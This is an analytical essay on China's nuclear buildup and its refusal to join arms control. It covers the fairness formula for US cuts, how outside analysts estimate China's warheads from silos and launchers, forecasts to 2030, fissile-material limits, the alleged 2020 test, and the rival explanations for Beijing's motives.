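Fu's version is the only recent one specific enough to calculate. To reach China's level, the United States must give up a share of its warheads equal to 1 − C/U, where C is the number of Chinese warheads and U is the number of US warheads. The table applies this formula to SIPRI's estimates for 2020 and 2026. China had about 320 warheads in 2020, while the United States had about 5,800 in its total inventory and 3,800 in its stockpile.

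| Measure | Ratio, 2020 | US cut required, 2020 | Ratio, 2026 | US cut required, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total inventory | 18 to 1 | 94% | 8 to 1 | 88% |
| Military stockpile | 12 to 1 | 92% | 6 to 1 | 83% |

The size of the required cut depends on the estimate of China's arsenal as well as on what is counted. Hiim and Trøan put China's stockpile in the "low 200s" in 2021, which would have made the stockpile ratio between 16 and 19 to 1. If one counts only deployed warheads, the cut required in 2026 is 98 per cent, though the Chinese figure is very uncertain. The United States already has fewer ICBM launchers than China and would not have to give up any.

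Most of the fall in the ratios comes from Chinese growth. American reductions alone would have left the ratio at about 16 to 1, with China still at 320 warheads. Chinese growth alone would have lowered it to about 9 to 1, with the American inventory still at 5,800. The gap in stockpiles narrowed by 400 warheads because China added 300 and the United States removed 100.

Taken literally, China's demand that the United States first cut to China's level means that each warhead China adds reduces the required cut by one. US intelligence expects China to have roughly 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). The United States would then need to cut its present stockpile of 3,700 by 73 per cent, and would not need to cut at all if China also reached 3,700. A ratio such as 6 to 1 is therefore a poor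 measure of whether the United States has done its part.

It also leaves out Russia. If the United States cut to 620 warheads alone, it would face 4,400 Russian ones, so it would want Russia to cut by 86 per cent at the same time. Fu put his condition only to the United States, which could not realistically meet it without at least Russia's agreement.

China already has more warheads than Britain or France, and either of them could now use the fairness argument against Beijing. China could point out that it did not start the arms race and still has far fewer weapons than the United States and Russia. But that would shift the argument from the size of an arsenal to its history. Even if a state builds so many weapons that it is no longer one of the smaller powers, the United States and Russia will always be the countries that built the most.

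If a "drastic" reduction instead meant Huang's 50 per cent, present stockpiles would fall to 1,850 warheads for the United States and 2,200 for Russia, each three to four times China's total. That would be a larger proportional cut than New START required, and far easier to imagine than 83 per cent. Whether Beijing would accept it as sufficient is unknown, because no Chinese official has given a figure for "drastic" since the condition became vague.

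### What happened after the leaders cut

The most obvious objection to the leader-first argument is that the leaders did cut, and China added warheads instead of reducing its own. Speakers at the 1982 session put the number of nuclear warheads at 40,000 or 50,000. The American and Russian inventories now total 10,462, about three-quarters below even the lower figure, whereas Huang had asked for a cut of half. START I limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads in 1991, and New START's ceiling was about a quarter of that, although the counting rules differed.

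Beijing can reply that Huang's condition had a second part, which the United States has not met. It is replacing most of its nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association reports that in December 2025 Congress was preparing to authorise $11 billion for Columbia-class submarines and $5.3 billion for a new ICBM, the Sentinel, in a single year. President Trump had announced in October that the country would resume nuclear testing. On a strict reading, the conditions of the 1982 offer have never been met. But Chinese officials have not relied on that reading. Fu's condition and the white paper's formula both concern the size of arsenals, and neither requires a halt to improvements.

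A better reply is that the two powers kept thousands of warheads and that in 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty, which had limited missile defences (D in the formula). American warhead cuts help a small power by raising the share of its force that survives, but new defences can cancel the gain. If American cuts doubled the survival rate to one in five for the state with 300 warheads in the earlier example, 60 warheads would survive and 40 would get past defences that can stop 20. If the defences then grew to stop 60, none would get through. The State Council Information Office also cites the American exit from the INF Treaty and says Washington has deliberately blurred the line between missile defence and strategic offence.

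This reply shows why a lower warhead count might not have reassured Beijing, but it explains the timing less well. The United States left the ABM Treaty about 18 years before China's arsenal began growing rapidly, and in August 2019 Gallagher wrote that China had not yet undertaken a major numerical buildup in response to American weapons and defences.

China kept its arsenal small for most of the period of deep cuts. Gallagher's account suggests that China's leaders wanted only the minimum means of retaliation and were confident that the United States could not destroy it, so they had little reason to build more, whatever the superpowers did. One could instead call the restraint a form of reciprocity, since a rising power could have used those years to catch up. China's arsenal grew later, when the United States and Russia had almost stopped cutting theirs. The two countries' combined stockpiles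 were about 8,300 warheads in 2021, on Hiim and Trøan's figures, and 8,100 in 2026.

The record is strong evidence that the largest powers cannot get others to cut by setting an example alone. It is weaker evidence against a bargain, because Washington and Moscow negotiated their reductions with each other, for their own reasons, and never offered Beijing a specific cut in exchange for a specific Chinese limit. Nobody knows whether China would have accepted such an offer.

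China did follow the superpowers on nuclear testing. In 1982 Huang demanded that they stop testing first, and both had stopped by the time China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The State Council Information Office says China has kept to a testing moratorium ever since. This sequence fits the leader-first argument well. China's security concerns may explain why it followed in this case, because a test ban applies the same rule to everyone and does not require a small power to reveal where its missiles are or to accept a lower number than its rivals. A warhead treaty would be harder to agree because it would raise both problems.

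### Did the setting change, or only the price?

Critics can also point out that China keeps changing its condition for joining arms control, which a government that never intends to join could do indefinitely. After the United States and Russia had cut their arsenals by more than half, China asked for "drastic" cuts, then for cuts to its own level, then for drastic cuts again.

Chinese officials can answer that the strategic setting has changed and that a condition written for 1982 no longer fits. A treaty limited missile defences then, and conventional missiles accurate enough to threaten silos were not yet a major concern, so the same halving would have made China safer then than it would today. This is a reasonable defence of a higher threshold but a much weaker defence of having none, since a state whose situation has changed can publish a new number or say which defences the other side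 would have to give up. The white paper does urge the United States, in a separate section on missiles, to stop developing global missile defences, but it does not say that China would accept any limit in return.

The third objection is that Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds China too. China usually replies that the duty falls most heavily on the states with the most weapons, and the 1978 declaration partly supports this. In it, member states agreed that disarmament should take account of the "relative qualitative and quantitative importance" of existing arsenals, and that no stage should reduce any state's security. The security strand rests on these premises, which the General Assembly had accepted by consensus before Huang gave his speech.

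But the same paragraphs only partly support China. Member states also wanted to ensure that no state would "obtain advantages over others at any stage", which an American negotiator could cite against cutting while China builds. They called for urgent negotiations to end the production of all types of nuclear weapons, without exempting the smaller arsenals. They also said that non-proliferation required the nuclear-weapon states as a group to undertake to stop the arms race. Read as a whole, the declaration suggests that the United States and Russia should make the largest cuts and that China should stop adding warheads in the meantime. Beijing has argued for the larger US and Russian cuts for more than forty years, but it now ignores the part that applies to its own arsenal.

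This gap feeds the suspicion that the argument is mainly an excuse. Analysts at the Arms Control Association write that Beijing has relied on the "special and primary" formula to avoid serious arms control discussions. The association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* sets the same formula beside reports that China has been loading missiles into its new silos, and quotes the Pentagon's view that Beijing shows "no appetite" for talks. Even if avoiding talks is Beijing's motive, that does not make the argument's premises false. A small arsenal is more vulnerable to a cap than a large one.

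Huang also offered a less moral explanation of such disputes. He told the Assembly that in an arms race, the side that is ahead tries to freeze the status quo and the side that is behind tries to catch up. He was speaking of the two superpowers, but the description also fits Marshall Billingslea's proposed cap on all warheads and the Chinese buildup that followed it. If that is what drives the disagreement, an American cut might change less than the leader-first argument implies. Hiim and Trøan thought China was unlikely to accept a cap in return for American reductions unless the cap was very high, and expected that any serious offer would have to include missile defence.

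## How large the buildup is and how it is measured

China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal. The figure of 620 warheads is an outside estimate, and so is every forecast of the arsenal's future size. Negotiators could not set a cap without knowing how much of that estimate is based on evidence and how much on assumption.

### From launchers to warheads

China keeps most of its warheads in tunnels and depots, where satellites can't see them. Launchers are harder to hide, because silos, submarine piers and garages for missile trucks are large and take a long time to build. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) uses the launchers to estimate the number of warheads. The analysts search commercial satellite images for new bases, which has become easier because China's armed forces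 now build to standard layouts. They use military parades, translated Chinese military texts and US government statements to work out which missile belongs at which base. Where they can, they also check their findings privately with officials.

For each type of missile or aircraft, the calculation amounts to

L × a × m

where L is the number of launchers, a is the share that have nuclear weapons assigned to them, and m is the number of warheads each of those carries. Satellite images give a good count of L, but the analysts have to infer a and m from other evidence. They then ask whether China has enough plutonium and enriched uranium to have made the total. For 2026 the FAS calculation looks like this:

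| Force | Launchers | Warheads | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos in three new desert fields | 320 | 150 | China has made about half the warheads these silos will need |
| Other ICBMs | 155 | 259 | One to five warheads per missile, depending on type |
| DF-26 intermediate-range missiles | 300 | 100 | A third of launchers have a nuclear role |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 72 | 72 | One warhead per missile |
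| Bombers | 20 | 20 | One missile per aircraft |
| Warheads for launchers not yet in service | none | 19 | China makes some warheads in advance |
| Total | 867 | 620 | |

Estimates of China's warheads depend heavily on judgement, as the DF-26 shows. This truck-launched missile has a range of about 4,000 kilometres and can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The Pentagon's count of its launchers rose from 18 in 2018 to 300 in 2025. If half of those launchers had a nuclear role instead of a third, China would have 50 more warheads, but the satellite images would look the same.

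Kristensen and his co-authors are more confident in their figures for China than in those for India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, but less confident than in those for the United States, Russia, Britain or France. They also warn that governments and independent analysts sometimes build on each other's numbers without saying so, which can make one guess look like several sources that agree.

### The silo fields found in 2021

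For decades China had only about twenty ICBMs in silos. In 2021 independent researchers, including the FAS team, found three large silo fields under construction in the northern deserts. By August, the Carnegie Endowment (2021) had reported more than 200 new silos and a modernisation programme moving at unprecedented speed. The final count was 320: 120 at Yumen in Gansu province, 110 at Hami in Xinjiang and 90 at Yulin in Inner Mongolia. Work had begun in March 2020. The silos stand about three kilometres apart, and the Yumen and Hami fields each cover more than 1,000 square kilometres.

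This discovery showed that the number of launchers (L) had risen by 320, but not what share of them were loaded (a) or how many warheads each missile carried (m). If the silos stay empty, they add no warheads. If each holds a missile with one warhead, they add 320. With three warheads per missile, they add 960, more than China's entire estimated stockpile in 2026.

The missile that seems to be going into the silos makes 960 unlikely for now. The Pentagon identifies it as a member of the DF-31 family, which FAS counts as carrying one warhead per missile. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2023 that one version could carry several, but this contradicted earlier US assessments, and the extra weight would shorten the missile's range. The DF-41 can carry up to three warheads, and the Pentagon wrote in 2024 that China appeared to be considering silos for it. China would probably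 have to put the DF-41 in silos, or develop a smaller warhead for the DF-31, before 960 became realistic.

The number of silos that hold missiles is also disputed. In December 2025 the Pentagon wrote that China had "likely loaded more than 100" of them. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, replied that FAS had regularly monitored the silo fields and had not found enough evidence to confirm this. He acknowledged that the Pentagon might be relying on human sources or intercepted communications. Missiles in silos may also have no warheads on them in peacetime.

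A finished silo may not work, either. US intelligence found in early 2024 that corruption in weapons procurement had left some silos with lids that did not open properly. That April and May, FAS saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. The covers were too low for crews to load missiles under them, and its analysts think workers were repairing or replacing the lids.

China is also adding about 30 silos in the mountains of its centre and east for the older, liquid-fuelled DF-5, which would bring the total for that missile from 18 to 48. These silos have received much less attention than the desert fields. One version of the DF-5 carries up to five warheads, so 30 silos filled with it would hold up to 150, the same number FAS now assigns to all 320 desert silos. The total would be lower if, as the Pentagon expects, some DF-5 brigades receive a version with a single, very large warhead.

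### Why the estimates differ

The table puts the main estimates since 2020 in order of date.

| Date | Estimate by | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Pentagon | low 200s |
| 2020 | SIPRI | about 320 |
| 2022 | Pentagon | more than 400 |
| 2023 | Pentagon | more than 500 |
| 2024 | Pentagon | more than 600 |
| January 2025 | SIPRI | about 600 |
| March 2025 | FAS | about 600 |
| December 2025 | Pentagon | low 600s through 2024 |
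| January 2026 | SIPRI | about 620 |
| 2026 | FAS | about 620 |

China's stockpile roughly tripled in four years by the Pentagon's figures and nearly doubled in six by SIPRI's. The two sources' estimates now almost agree, so the difference in growth comes from their starting estimates. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) gives about 290 warheads for 2019, which is closer to SIPRI's figure for 2020 than to the Pentagon's.

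Part of the gap probably comes from what each organisation counts. The Pentagon has described its figures as "operational" warheads, while FAS and SIPRI also include warheads that China has made for missiles still entering service. The Pentagon can also draw on secret intelligence, which it rarely publishes, and Kristensen and colleagues caution that official assessments can reflect worst-case thinking. Chinese officials call the Pentagon's claims exaggerated. They have barely acknowledged the silo fields but have not denied building them.

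The recent agreement between the estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks because they are not fully independent. Kristensen and Korda, two members of the FAS team, wrote SIPRI's chapter as a summary of their more detailed FAS findings, so the SIPRI and FAS rows of the table are one estimate published twice. The FAS figure also depends partly on the Pentagon's. FAS analysts write that they can reproduce a total above 600 from the forces they can observe only if they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Without those warheads, their method gives about 460. The other 160 may well exist, but there is little public evidence for them.

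### A slower year and the forecast for 2030

The Pentagon reported on 23 December 2025 that China's stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and that China's warhead production had slowed. It still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) notes that the Pentagon did not explain the slowdown.

No newer edition seems to have appeared by the Shenzhen summit in November 2026. El Cronista called the December report the latest that week, and *China’s nuclear buildup is ‘hot and heavy,’ Trump says* (Tang, 2026) still quoted its 2024 figure the day after the summit. The newest Pentagon count was by then almost two years out of date. James Adams, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), gave Congress a more recent assessment in 2026. According to UNIAN's *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для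 рішучої бійки за Тайвань*, he put the stockpile at more than 600, expected about 400 more over five years, and said the number of ICBMs had stayed at about 400.

That leaves about 150 of the 550 ICBM launchers the Pentagon counts without a missile so far. FAS counts only 475 launchers, possibly because the Pentagon includes some that are still under construction. If missile production has stalled, China has less reason to hurry with warheads. This may be one reason for the slower year, but there is no public evidence that it is.

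China would now have to add warheads much faster to meet the 2030 forecast. SIPRI estimates that it added about 20 in 2025. At that rate, its arsenal would grow from 620 warheads in January 2026 to about 720 by the end of 2030. Reaching 1,000 by then would require about 76 a year. China has apparently grown its arsenal that fast before, since the Pentagon's own figures imply about 100 a year between 2020 and 2024.

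Filling the silos with single-warhead missiles would not be enough to reach the Pentagon's forecast of 1,000 warheads. FAS calculates that putting one such missile in each of the 320 desert silos would raise the number of warheads on China's ICBMs from just over 400 today to about 600. That would bring the whole stockpile to roughly 800. The other 200 would have to come from more DF-5s, submarines or DF-26s, or from missiles with several warheads each. Kristensen and colleagues consider the forecast feasible but say it depends on these choices. They think the Pentagon simply extended the growth of 2019 to 2023.

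Extending the same line to 2035 gives about 1,500 warheads. The Pentagon published that forecast in its 2022 report but has not repeated it in the three reports since. It is no longer the official American view, though people still cite it as such.

Trump went beyond all of these forecasts after the summit, saying of China's arsenal that "they'll catch us within 10 years". To match the current American stockpile of 3,700 warheads by 2036, China would have to add more than 300 a year, three times its fastest pace by the Pentagon's count. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile. But China already has more ICBM launchers than the United States.

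### Submarines and the Pacific test of July 2026

China has six Type 094 missile submarines, each with 12 launch tubes. FAS assigns one warhead to each of their 72 missiles. US intelligence has written that the newest missile, the JL-3, can deliver "multiple" warheads but has not said that it does. If each of the 72 missiles carried three warheads, the stockpile would be 144 warheads larger than the present estimate.

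The JL-3 has been replacing the JL-2 and differs from it mainly in range. A JL-2 flies about 7,200 kilometres, far enough to reach Alaska, Hawaii and Guam from waters near China but not the continental United States. A JL-3 flies about 10,000 kilometres and could reach the north-western part of the continental United States from China's northern waters, but not from the South China Sea, where the submarines have their main base.

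These boats are noisier than American and Russian ones. By one estimate, the first Type 094s were about a hundred times louder than the quietest foreign submarines, although later boats are probably quieter. The Pentagon reported that "near-continuous" patrols had begun in 2021, but FAS found all six submarines in port or at the shipyard in images from 8 March 2026. China therefore does not always have a submarine at sea. A quieter class, the Type 096, has been delayed.

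On 6 July 2026 a Chinese nuclear-powered submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. The official news agency announced the launch 59 minutes later, according to Global Times' *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026). China did not name the missile, and experts disagree about which one it was. Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military analyst, told the newspaper it was believed to be the submarine missile China paraded in September 2025, the JL-3. Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on China's arsenal, also thought it was probably a JL-3, Philenews' *Κίνα* (2026) reports. FAS believes it was a JL-2 that flew to its full range for the first time, landing more than 7,200 kilometres away.

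If the missile was a JL-3, the navy was demonstrating the weapon it now relies on. A JL-2 test would show little about China's ability to reach the continental United States, and the missile would be an odd choice because the navy had apparently just finished replacing it. In either case, the launch did not raise any estimate of China's warhead count. Japan, Australia and New Zealand protested the launch. Japan had asked China to reconsider, and other governments in the region learned of it only shortly beforehand.

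South China Morning Post's *Nuclear-powered Chinese submarine fires test missile in the Pacific* (2026) describes the launch as the first known Chinese missile test from a submarine since 1982. That conflicts with the FAS account, which lists a first JL-3 test in November 2018 and at least two more since. The newspaper's description may be true only of tests that China announced. Beijing used to keep such launches quiet, but it has now publicised two long-range tests over the Pacific in two years, this one and an ICBM launch in September 2024.

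### Bombers and early warning

China's air force dropped at least 12 of the nuclear weapons that the country exploded in tests between 1965 and 1979, but its nuclear mission then lapsed for decades as missiles improved. The Pentagon reported in 2018 that the air force had regained the mission. FAS now counts about 20 nuclear-capable H-6N bombers at one base, Neixiang in Henan province, and sees similar construction at a possible second base. Each bomber can carry an air-launched ballistic missile.

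With these aircraft, China has nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air, as the United States and Russia do, but its air component is small. The H-6N cannot fly between continents, and a longer-range stealth bomber, the H-20, is not in service. In February 2026 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers called China "a regional bomber force at best".

Early warning may matter more than the bombers, although it does not appear in any warhead count. The Pentagon estimates that China probably had five warning satellites by early 2025. According to Korda, the Pentagon assesses that they can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars could then confirm the attack. Since an ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China, China's leaders might have time to fire their own missiles before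 the first ones landed.

Launching on warning raises s, the share of the force that survives, in the second-strike formula N × s − D, because a missile that has left its silo cannot be destroyed there. Early warning therefore makes silos more valuable to China. The Pentagon concludes that China is moving towards launching on warning. Kristensen and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive, since China could use faster launch procedures to protect its forces in a crisis without planning to fire on a warning alone.

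### Plutonium and enriched uranium

Modern warheads generally need both plutonium and highly enriched uranium, so a country's stocks of these materials limit how many it can build. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated in 2023 that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons. The largest possible arsenal is the plutonium stock divided by the amount of plutonium in each warhead.

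China keeps p secret, but the formula can be turned round to ask how little plutonium each warhead would have to contain:

| Arsenal | Plutonium available per warhead |
|---|---|
| 620, the present estimate | 4.7 kg |
| 780, with one warhead in each desert silo | 3.7 kg |
| 1,000, the forecast for 2030 | 2.9 kg |
| 1,420, with three warheads in each desert silo | 2.0 kg |

The second and fourth rows start from the 460 warheads that FAS can account for without the new silos. FAS judges that China's existing plutonium stock might support about 1,000 warheads. That stock could supply one warhead per silo, but three per silo would probably require new plutonium. That need is the strongest reason to doubt the highest estimate for the silo fields.

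China appears to have stopped making weapon-grade plutonium in the mid-1980s, or to have made little since the early 1990s. The Pentagon wrote in 2024 that China would "probably" have to resume production this decade to supply its growing stockpile. Zhang considers fissile material a weaker constraint than analysts often assume. These views may differ less than they seem to, because the existing stock could support an arsenal of about 1,000 warheads, and the shortage would come after that.

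New plutonium could come from two fast breeder reactors at Xiapu on the south-east coast. Reactors of this type can produce more plutonium than they consume. By one estimate, the pair could yield over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. That would be enough for about 114 warheads at 2.9 kilograms each, close to the Pentagon's estimate of the average annual growth in China's arsenal between 2020 and 2024. China insists that the reactors are purely civilian, and some experts consider them a very inefficient way to make weapons material. Other countries have had serious trouble running such reactors.

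The first reactor began operating at low power in mid-2023 and was probably still undergoing tests in early 2025. At the start of 2026, FAS could not tell whether the reactor was supplying electricity. China also needs reprocessing plants to separate the plutonium from used fuel, and it is building three in Gansu province, the last planned for the early 2030s. It reportedly opened two large uranium enrichment plants in 2023. Outsiders could once follow part of this through China's reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency on its civilian plutonium, but China has filed none since 2017.

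### The alleged test of 22 June 2020

The United States accuses China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon during the buildup. In February 2026, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a "yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020. He also accused China of preparing tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons", far below the Hiroshima bomb's roughly 15,000 tons. China's ambassador to the UN in Vienna called the charge "completely groundless".

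The seismic record is inconclusive. The organisation that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty confirmed that its stations had detected two small events near Lop Nur, China's test site, on that date. Both were far weaker than a 500-ton explosion, the smallest its network can reliably identify, and it said it could not confidently determine their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic institute, said a small natural earthquake remained possible. Washington has published no further evidence.

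Commercial images show new buildings, drill rigs and at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur. This work would be useful for a nuclear test, but it is also consistent with experiments that produce no nuclear yield, which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows. The treaty bans any nuclear explosion, however small, so the alleged test would have breached China's commitment as a signatory, although China has not ratified the treaty.

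A small test might help China develop a warhead that needs less plutonium or fits more easily beside others on one missile, which would allow a larger arsenal. But the buildup does not depend on testing. Zhang finds that China is using designs it completed before it stopped testing in 1996, and FAS thinks China could make a low-yield weapon by modifying an existing warhead. The testing allegation matters more for trust in Chinese commitments than for the warhead count.

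### Forecasts that were too high and too low

US intelligence has overestimated China's arsenal before. In 1984 the DIA credited China with 150 to 360 warheads and projected more than 800 by 1994, an increase that never happened. In 1999 the agency projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the Pentagon's count for that year and well above SIPRI's 320. In 2019 an unnamed expert in Beijing told George Perkovich, with good reason, that such projections were always far too high.

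The forecast he doubted, that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade, was technically correct but understated the growth. By the Pentagon's own count, the stockpile had roughly doubled by 2022. The Pentagon raised its forecast in November 2021, after the discovery of the silo fields, to 700 warheads by 2027 and possibly 1,000 by 2030. The 2027 figure may prove somewhat high, since China would have to add about 80 warheads to reach it and added only about 20 in 2025.

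The DIA had expected a rapid expansion in the 1980s and 1990s that did not happen. Its 2019 forecast of the arsenal's growth, made before China began digging the silos in March 2020, was too low. Neither error justifies raising or lowering the current forecast by a fixed amount. More useful evidence would be whether China starts adding to its missile inventory again, fills the remaining silos, or begins producing plutonium for weapons in the Xiapu reactors.

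## Why China built while refusing limits

China had been building its new silo fields for about four months when Fu Cong told journalists in July 2020 that it would join talks once the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. Beijing has not explained the silos, so outsiders have to infer why it is building up its arsenal. Some think China feared losing its second-strike capability. Others think its leaders wanted leverage over American policy, protection for a war over Taiwan, or equality with the two larger powers before any negotiation. The case for the leader cutting first depends heavily on which explanation is right, because American cuts might ease China's fear but could also reward it for pursuing those other aims.

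### A force built for a different enemy

Zhang, a nuclear policy researcher at Harvard, argues that China has always based the size of its nuclear force on whichever country its leaders saw as the main threat. In 1965 they approved four types of missile, each for different targets, ranging from American bases in Taiwan to the continental United States. After border clashes in 1969, the Soviet Union became the chief enemy, and Mao Zedong sought better relations with the United States. By the 1980s China could retaliate against Soviet cities. Its leaders judged that sufficient and stopped producing material for more warheads, although they had almost no means of doing the same to the United States, then a near-ally.

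On this account, Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011 and decided how large a new force should be during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. In 2019, most of China's warheads were still on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Only missiles that can reach the adversary count towards N in the second-strike formula N × s − D, so an arsenal can become too small when the adversary changes, even if the arsenal stays the same. The later change of adversary would explain why China reacted so little when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

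The silos fit this explanation fairly well. An attacker who could not tell which of the 320 desert silos held missiles would have to hit them all. At two warheads per silo, that would take 640 warheads, nearly half the number the United States has on its ICBMs and submarines. China could gain this protection without filling every silo.

Beijing's complaints about missile defence also fit this explanation. Zhao and Stefanovich (2023) write in *Missile Defense and the Strategic Relationship* that China sees American missile defence as a greater potential threat to its deterrent than other American capabilities. In May 2026 China and Russia jointly called Golden Dome, the American missile defence plan, "a clear threat to strategic stability", according to Wang's *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*. But Golden Dome cannot have caused China to build the silos,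 because it began digging them years before Washington announced the plan.

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that military calculations were the main driver. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, gives four reasons:

- China did not expand its arsenal significantly after President Ronald Reagan launched a missile defence programme in 1983 or after the ABM Treaty ended, and later American improvements were gradual.
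- Silos are a costly answer to missile defence. Decoys, manoeuvring missiles and launches from poorly covered directions would do more, and Russia, which had the same worry, developed new delivery systems instead.
- Shortly before foreign researchers found the silos, senior Chinese experts were arguing that the deterrent remained largely credible and needed only modest improvement.
- Beijing met the discovery with silence and then denial, and state media called the silos windmills. If American weapons had caused the buildup, Beijing could have said so and put pressure on Washington.

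Zhang's argument that China's adversary changed answers the historical objection, but Zhao replies that Chinese planners had long assumed the worst case, an all-out American first strike, so greater hostility should not have changed their calculations. The two scholars therefore disagree about whether China ever built its old force to survive an American attack. China's small number of old ICBM silos fits Zhang's view better, although China later added truck-mounted missiles.

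The objection to silos counts against missile defence as the cause, but much less against fear of a disarming strike, and Zhao accepts that silos help protect against one. The experts' surprise is harder to weigh. Many of them did not know about the programme because of the secrecy Zhao describes, though their technical judgement may still have been sound.

Beijing's denials are also a problem for Zhao's own explanation, since a government that builds weapons to impress Washington has little reason to call them windmills. He suggests that Beijing wanted to deflect international pressure and buy time, and expected American intelligence to detect the weapons anyway, but a government concerned only with survival could have reasoned the same way.

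### Weapons meant to change American policy

Zhao traces the buildup to Xi's view of power. Xi expected the United States to resist China's rise more fiercely as the gap between the two countries narrowed. He also seems to believe that a formidable nuclear arsenal changes how other governments judge the balance of power, so a larger one should make Washington more cautious and eventually willing to accept China's political system and what Beijing calls its core interests. The Chinese military calls this role "strategic counterbalance".

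The evidence comes mainly from speeches and military writings. In December 2012, soon after taking power, Xi told the missile force to become "powerful", a word earlier leaders had rarely used for it. At the end of 2015 he made it a full military service, the Rocket Force, and told it to improve its counterbalance capabilities. When he visited its headquarters in 2016, he told it to speed up. In March 2021 he ordered the armed forces to "accelerate" the construction of strategic deterrent systems.

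Zhao and Zhang place the main decision in the same few years, so the timing does not show who is right. It does suggest that the American campaign for three-way talks was not the original cause of the buildup. The March 2021 order came a year after work on the silos began, so it can only have added to a programme already under way.

Status alone cannot explain the growth, since Deng Xiaoping kept the arsenal small even though he said in 1988 that China would not have been called a major power without its bombs and satellites. Zhao argues that the new element was fear for the survival of Communist Party rule. The Ministry of State Security reportedly warned in 2020 that China faced its worst international environment since 1989 and should prepare for armed confrontation with the United States. That August, a month after Fu set his condition, *Managing the Sino-American Dispute Over Missile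 Defense* (Zhao 2020) described an unusually open Chinese debate about the arsenal. Supporters believed expansion was the key to preventing war with Washington and that "nothing else could work".

No senior official has explained how more warheads would soften American export controls or end criticism of China's human rights record. The Soviet Union faced sanctions and political pressure despite its vast arsenal, which is a good reason to doubt the strategy, but Xi may still believe in it. In Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2026), Zhao argues that Beijing sees Washington's greater caution over Taiwan since Trump returned to office as confirmation that the strategy works. Trump's interest in business deals could also explain that caution. Zhao adds that American interventions in Venezuela and Iran in 2026 reminded Beijing that Washington still topples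 authoritarian governments, and that many Chinese strategists think it does so when those governments are militarily weak.

Evidence is mixed for the prediction in *Dangerous Parallax* (Zhao 2024) that Beijing would "double down" on its arsenal after Trump's re-election. SIPRI estimates that China added few warheads in 2025, but warhead counts lag behind decisions, and in March 2026 China announced that it would "strengthen and enlarge" its strategic deterrent.

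### A shield for a war over Taiwan

If the United States could not use nuclear weapons against China without losing its own cities, its threats to escalate a war over Taiwan would be less believable. China could then rely on its conventional forces, which Chinese strategists increasingly expect to win close to home. The Economist took this view in a November 2026 article, which Hindustan Times republished as *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up*. It argued that China wants its new weapons to deter American intervention and give it "coercive power" as well as protection.

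Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* also raises the possibility that China wants its larger arsenal for coercion, noting that it has abandoned minimal deterrence without a clear doctrinal explanation. But the lack of explanation is weak evidence of an aggressive plan, since China was also secretive when its arsenal was small. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing wants to avoid being coerced by the United States, especially over Taiwan. Satellite images can't show which motive is right, because both call for the same missiles.

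A government preparing for a war over Taiwan would also want accurate regional weapons, and China has built many, including the DF-26. Zhao thinks China's armed forces want to be able to answer a limited American nuclear strike in kind. This would be a large change, because Chinese strategists used to believe that any nuclear exchange would quickly become an all-out one. But he argues against regional nuclear fighting as the main motive, because more than 300 silos for intercontinental missiles have no direct role in a regional exchange. His objection is sound, but it does not apply to the shield, which depends on China's ability to hit American cities with intercontinental missiles.

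China's no-first-use pledge may not rule out nuclear threats. Zhao cites Chinese military writings, disclosed in the mid-2000s, about "lowering the nuclear coercion threshold", which meant threatening nuclear use in response to a major conventional attack. He infers that the Rocket Force thinks China can make such threats without breaking the pledge, as long as it does not fire first. Many Chinese experts also concluded from the war in Ukraine that President Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats had limited Western help to Kyiv. The Economist calls the pledge "probably now no more than a figleaf". But Zhao expects Beijing to keep it, because China's conventional forces are growing stronger and nuclear escalation would favor the United States.

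### Parity before talks

The Economist also maintains that China will not join three-way talks "until it achieves parity with the other two". China would supposedly first match the roughly 1,780 weapons that the United States and Russia each keep at readiness, in about 2035. It could leave matching the much larger number of American and Russian warheads in storage until later. In this theory, the aim of parity explains both the buildup and the refusal. It also fits Fu's condition, which was a demand for equality too.

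The numbers are less convincing. The 1,780 figure refers to deployed warheads, of which China seems to have very few. If China's whole stockpile reached 1,780, it would still be less than half the size of the current American stockpile. The Economist bases its timetable on the Pentagon's assessment, but the Pentagon's 2022 forecast for 2035 was 1,500. To reach 1,780 by the end of 2035, China would have to add about 116 warheads a year.

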